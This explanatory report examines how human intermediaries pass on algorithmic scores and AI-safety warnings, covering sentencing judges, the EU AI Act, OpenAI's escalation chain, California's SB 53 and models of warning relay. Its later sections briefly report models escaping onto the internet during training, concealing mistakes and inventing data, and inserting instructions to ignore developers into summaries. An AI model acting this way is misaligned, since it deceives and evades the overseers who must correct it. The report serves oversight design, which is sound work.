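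The share of low-risk offenders given alternatives ranged from 7% to 85% across individual judges. Much of that spread could be chance, since there were only about 21 such cases per judge. If every judge had handled that many and been equally likely to give an alternative, the rates would still have ranged from around 15% to 70%. Chance is a weaker explanation for the differences between the state's 31 court circuits. Their rates ranged from 22% to 67%, while chance alone would produce a range of roughly 33% to 52%.

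In a survey of Virginia's 161 circuit judges, 85 replied. About half said they always or almost always considered the score, and about a third said they usually did. One judge paid it very little attention and compared using it to consulting psychics. Seven in ten thought their area had too few alternatives to prison, and judges used alternatives more often where more treatment was available. Many of the judges who departed from the recommendation may therefore have believed the score but had nowhere to send the person.

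Six in ten respondents thought judges would choose alternatives more often if they had to write down a reason for rejecting one, although two thirds opposed such a rule. Kentucky's experience suggests judges can satisfy this kind of rule without thinking much about the score. From 2013, judges there had to give written reasons if they required cash bail from someone rated low or moderate risk. Some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger". The share of defendants released rose after Kentucky required risk assessments in 2011 and again after the 2013 change, but it fell back each time, and by 2015 it was lower than before 2011.

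### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the people involved with an AI system as well as the system itself. Three of its articles, which apply to systems the act classes as high-risk, are particularly relevant to passing on a score. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a high-risk system.

| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 14 | Providers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. |
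| 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. |
| 86 | Deployers must explain the system's role in certain decisions to people whom those decisions harm. |

In 2026 the EU postponed Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses are listed in Annex III, such as those in employment, education, law enforcement and, according to National Law Review, credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A hospital's deterioration software would probably fall under the later date.

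The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the technical standards companies need in order to comply with the act were late. It also weakened the duty on organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, which already applied, and now they only have to support its development. This could matter when people pass on results, because some, like the HIV counsellors, distort them without meaning to.

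Article 14 warns specifically about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It doesn't address the opposite problem of withholding or softening a correct score. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs include every run, they could show a loan officer's repeated attempts, but they wouldn't show what the nurse told the doctor.

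For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 usually requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks let the second person catch the first one's mistakes. If each person misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. That rises to 20% if the second person simply accepts the first one's judgment.

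Article 86 comes closest to addressing the problem that the SCHUFA case exposed. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the article covers decisions a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. A bank couldn't avoid the duty to explain its refusals by having an employee sign each one. The bank must give the explanation, and the system's provider must supply instructions that make this possible.

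To explain the system's role accurately, the bank would need to know what its staff did with the score. Saying that the score was one of several factors would be misleading if the loan officer always followed it. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so a patient on the ward probably couldn't use it to find out what the nurse had told the doctor.

It is also unclear whether people can rely on Article 86 yet. The amended dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* don't postpone it, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system won't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

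### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. In his view, people generally can't oversee algorithms as the policies expect, because they often follow bad recommendations and override good ones. But the promise of oversight reassures the public, so a government can adopt a system that would otherwise be too unreliable or controversial. When the system fails, the overseer can end up in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

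*Loomis* gives this argument some support. The Wisconsin court accepted a secret formula partly because the judge still made the decision, but it had no evidence that judges could recognise a wrong score. Pretrial officers who depart from a grid because they fear blame also don't provide the check that such a policy is meant to provide.

One reply is that without an oversight requirement, the same system might be used with nobody checking it. Even an overseer who catches few errors may catch the slipped blood-pressure cuff. The loan officers at the six Swiss banks did better, since their changes helped predict which clients would default. There are also reasons to involve a person even if decisions become no more accurate, because a person can hear an objection and explain a decision to whoever it affects.

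This reply doesn't fully answer Green, who isn't proposing to remove people and leave the algorithms in charge. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. They would then have to submit this justification to public review. The Swiss banks might pass this test with their default records, but the federal probation service would struggle to justify its overrides as predictions.

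His proposal would take time and money, and an agency could choose easy test cases. The proposal would also need a measure of success that includes goals other than accuracy, such as giving people a fair hearing. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require less. Overseers must be trained and able to override the system, but no one has to show that the overrides improve decisions.

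## What the evidence implies for layered AI oversight

The people with the power to stop an AI system usually learn about its faults from someone else. A monitoring program raises an alert, an analyst reads it, and a team lead, executives, directors, auditors and regulators hear later versions of what the analyst saw. Applying the evidence from hospitals, banks and courts to this chain is largely inference, because that evidence mostly concerns scores about people, such as patients and borrowers, rather than warnings about the AI itself.

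### An alert's way to the board

OpenAI has published enough about its procedures for us to follow an alert through most of them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. A model reaches the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

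The Japanese report also describes an incident on 20 September 2026, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the job.

OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have helped little if most of the 2.5 hours passed before anyone gave the order, for instance while staff worked out what the alert meant or looked for someone who could authorise a stop. The company has also made some stops automatic, which removes people from the most urgent step in those cases.

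Slower decisions involve more people. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is, which teams to notify and whether the law requires a report. Any of these decisions can stop a warning from going further. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards when the company is deciding whether to release a model. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

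| Who | What they probably see | Original or summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The alert and the record of what the model did | Original |
| Team lead | The analyst's account, and the record if they open it | Mostly summary |
| Safety Advisory Group | Test results and written assessments | Some of both |
| Executives | The group's recommendation | Summary |
| Board committee | The executives' decision and their reasons | Summary |
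| Outside assessors | Whatever evidence the company agrees to show them | Depends on the agreement |
| State of California | Regular risk summaries and short incident reports | Summary |

California law determines the last row. The other rows are inferences from each person's role, and a director who asks for the original record may well get it.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments about risk like those in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. A safety case could reduce uncertainty absorption because it gives reviewers the evidence along with the conclusion. But its writers choose which evidence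 to include, and they may want the training to continue.

Outside auditors could provide a separate view. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

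Auditors' access to information matters at least as much as when they finish, because an auditor who reads only what staff prepare still depends on the same chain of people to pass information on. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models and monitoring from inside the company, which could become a direct channel. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

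### What California hears

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form has to cover only the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

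Many warnings wouldn't qualify as critical safety incidents under the law. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that reached the internet through a network fault and hurt nobody might not count. The law also doesn't define discovery, so a company could argue that the 15 days begin when senior staff classify the incident rather than when the analyst reads the alert.

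SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who never received a warning could honestly deny there was a problem. A company may therefore be legally safer when warnings don't reach its executives, unless a court decides the executives should have asked.

OpenAI also discloses some incidents voluntarily. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case and can appeal to senior leadership if they disagree with a decision not to publish. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12.

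The first six cases came out in September 2026, and the earliest had happened the previous October. Yet OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the last six months. If both are right, at least four months passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the earliest case, and a faster reporting procedure wouldn't have helped during that time.

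### Five people and one warning

Suppose a warning has to pass through five people, each with a 90% chance of passing it on. The chance that it reaches the end is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Each person would have to pass on about 98% of warnings to raise that chance to 90%. Removing two people from the chain would raise it from 59% to 73%.

A second chain helps more. If each of n people passes on a warning with probability p, and k such chains work independently, the chance that at least one delivers it is

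1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ

With five people in each chain, two chains deliver 83% of warnings and three deliver 93%.

The formula assumes that when one chain fails, the other is no more likely to fail. But people in both chains may own shares in the company or be working towards the same release date. Suppose half of all warnings are routine and the other half would delay a release, and each chain delivers 98% of the first kind but only 20% of the second. Each chain still delivers 59% of warnings overall, but the two together deliver 68% instead of the 83% the formula predicts, and only 36% of the warnings that would delay a release. A company that tested its chains with routine warnings would find that they deliver nearly all of them.

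Two chains can also share a person. If both end with the same executive, and she acts on only half of the warnings she hears, 44% of warnings are acted on. Adding more chains could never raise this above 50%.

This could happen outside companies too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House also negotiated the companies' audit pledges. If it wanted to protect that agreement, warnings from both the centre and an auditor could stall there.

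Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The AI companies have agreed to hire their own auditors, which is closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

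### Reluctance to deliver bad news

People are less willing to pass on bad news than good news, even when they have no stake in it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, short for keeping mum about undesirable messages. They designed their 1970 experiment to rule out other reasons for silence, such as the messenger's relationship with the recipient or an obvious punishment for delivering the message, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*.

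A field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), found something similar among strangers. The researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. In every city except Madrid, people returned more cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important. The finders didn't know the recipient and could hardly expect blame, so fear of punishment can't explain much of the difference.

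In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, participants were about equally reluctant to give bad news whether the recipient had contacted them in person, by text message or by email. Their reluctance seemed to come more from a private fear of upsetting the recipient than from concern about how they would look. If so, an anonymous reporting line would protect an analyst from blame but wouldn't remove all of her reluctance. This fear may be weaker in AI companies, though, because telling a director about a faulty model is less distressing than telling a stranger about a family illness. Fear of delaying a colleague's project is probably a bigger obstacle.

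The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. The fleet eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

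An estimate can shrink this much without anyone telling a large lie. In a chain of five people, each would only have to divide the risk by four to turn 1 in 100 into roughly 1 in 100,000. But Feynman compared opinions rather than tracing a message up the hierarchy, and the managers may have arrived at their figure separately. The commission's findings about the night before the launch are better evidence of a failed relay. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching in the cold, and their own managers overruled them. The officials who made the final decision didn't know that the engineers still objected.

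### When a warning should stop

Oversight would also fail if everyone in the chain passed on every alert. OpenAI had 10,000 AI agents work on a single mathematical problem, and no director could read every alert from a job of that size. Suppose monitoring software raises 1,000 alerts a month, ten of them real, and each reviewer independently passes on 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones.

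| Reviewers in the chain | Real warnings that get through | False alarms that get through | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| One | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Two | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Three | 7.3 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Five | 5.9 | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

Whether another reviewer is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed warning is compared with a false alarm. The first reviewer loses one real warning and removes 940 false alarms, so she helps unless a missed warning is more than 940 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold falls to about 52 times for the second reviewer and about three for the third. If a warning concerns a possible catastrophe, even the second reviewer may do more harm than good.

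A company could also let either of two reviewers send a warning to the board without the other's agreement. Together they would pass on 99% of the real warnings and about 10% of the false ones. The board would still have to read around 100 warnings a month, so this would suit only the most serious kinds of warning.

These figures also assume that every reviewer examines the original evidence. A manager who reads only the analyst's summary has less information, so he may dismiss real warnings without removing many false ones. Duke's hospital stopped using a charge nurse who only forwarded messages, but kept the nurse who read the charts. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily make a system safer, although a long list of them can reassure the public. Green fears that human oversight in general can have this effect.

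### How AI warnings differ from scores

The people who pass on AI warnings get little feedback about which ones they were right to hold back, and their judgment is harder to check than that of the Swiss loan officers Brown and colleagues studied. A bank finds out within a year or two whether a borrower defaults, but a company that stops a training run may never learn whether the model would have done harm.

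An AI system can also be a less reliable source than a hospital's deterioration score, which can be wrong but doesn't conceal its errors. According to Fried and Sabin, models aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data during the training of one OpenAI model. When an AI system writes the first account of its own behaviour, the message may be distorted before any person reads it.

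Intermediaries in AI oversight may have an advantage, because an analyst at an AI company may understand the model much better than a nurse understands deterioration software. Such an analyst can recognise a false alarm caused by a broken test. The loan officers' changes helped when they had information that the score lacked, and the analyst will often have such information too.

### Keeping the original and comparing it

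A company should start by preserving the raw output, because several of the other remedies depend on it. Much of the best evidence of hidden changes came from records that someone had kept, such as the European bank's archive of deleted runs. Similarly, when a developer redacts information from a safety document it must publish, SB 53 requires it to keep that information for five years.

This remedy should transfer well, since an investigator needs the original message in both lending and AI oversight. Its main risks are to security and candour. Detailed logs can reveal trade secrets, and staff who expect lawyers to read the logs may prefer not to look at them, like the physicians who said they would avoid opening an AI recommendation. The company must also keep a record of what the model did, not just the model's own summary. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found 27 summaries in which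 an unreleased model had inserted improper instructions, including directions to ignore developers' messages.

An auditor could then compare a random sample of alerts with what the board received. The sample has to be drawn from all alerts, including those that nobody passed on. If staff wrongly stopped or softened 20 warnings in a quarter, checking a random 5% of alerts would give a 64% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 10% would give an 88% chance.

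The Gujarat trial provides some support for comparing samples, but it also changed how auditors were paid and assigned at the same time. The European bank's random checks of loan documents didn't stop its officers from altering figures. Comparing samples also takes skilled people's time, and in AI oversight they would have to judge whether an alert had deserved attention without anything like a loan default rate to check their judgment against.

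A company could avoid that problem by planting test alerts whose seriousness it already knew, as Biro and colleagues planted errors in draft replies to patients. If 12 out of 20 test alerts reached the board, the true rate would probably be somewhere between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but it would distinguish a chain that usually works from one that rarely does. Too many test alerts could lead staff to treat real ones as tests.

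### Going around the chain

A direct channel lets a director read the alert herself or hear from the analyst. A team lead who knew that directors might open the log could also summarise it more carefully, since BancaMia's committees reached more decisions when they merely expected a score. This effect of expectation seems likely to carry over to AI companies, although the study didn't involve a board. But reading the original may not undo a slanted summary. In Jagiello and Hills' retelling experiment, access to the original articles made people's messages more accurate but didn't reduce their negative bias.

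A direct channel doesn't help if nobody uses it. The Dutch police managers left the crime map to their intelligence officers and didn't notice when the officers stopped using its predictions. Directors have little time and may misread a technical log, so direct access probably works best for a few serious kinds of alert. The company should choose these before anyone knows whose project a warning will delay.

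California's SB 53 creates a direct channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must let them report serious dangers anonymously and must update them monthly on the investigation. The company has to share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. These employees can also go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the company can't retaliate.

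Quarterly sharing is slow. A report would wait six or seven weeks on average, whereas OpenAI's pause in its most advanced training lasted only from 20 September to 1 October. Anonymity also has limits in a small team, where the details that make a warning hard to dismiss may identify its author.

Other employees must rely mainly on older whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this law can still help them, because a company that fails to meet its SB 53 duties is breaking California law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that people also need to be able to report catastrophic risks from lawful federal activity, which SB 53 excludes.

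### Forms, reasons and rotation

A fixed reporting format makes it easier to notice when someone has left something out. Virginia's pretrial officers recommended release more often with a decision grid, which is some evidence that structure changes what people pass on. But a bad format can hide information, as Pennsylvania's did by giving low-risk and high-risk defendants the same label.

A form for AI warnings could include fields for how often similar alerts had turned out to be real, who disagrees with the assessment, and what evidence would change it. SB 53 requires none of these in an incident report. Forms cost little, but they work best for familiar problems. AI failures vary far more than credit applications do, so forms may help only with common kinds of alert.

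Companies can also require people to record their reasons for changing or stopping a warning, so that an auditor can find out which reasons tend to be good ones. However, judges in Kentucky satisfied a similar rule by writing "flight risk", and Virginia's officers expressed some of their disagreement in ways that didn't count as overrides. The same would probably happen at an AI company, where people could just as easily write "low severity".

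Under OpenAI's governance framework, when the company makes a decision about a whole model, it documents why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold, so someone can later check whether any of them has occurred. An analyst who closed an alert could do the same, for example by writing that the flagged activity was harmless as long as the model had no access to company email. This would take longer than ticking a box, so a company might require it only for serious alerts.

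Rotation is the hardest remedy to transfer to AI oversight. The Argentine bank's loan officers became more candid because a successor would soon see the same borrower. AI companies replace their models within months, so a new analyst may never work with the model her predecessor kept quiet about. Rotation also loses expertise, which is scarce in this field. A company might get some of the benefit by having each new analyst review the preserved records of alerts her predecessor closed.
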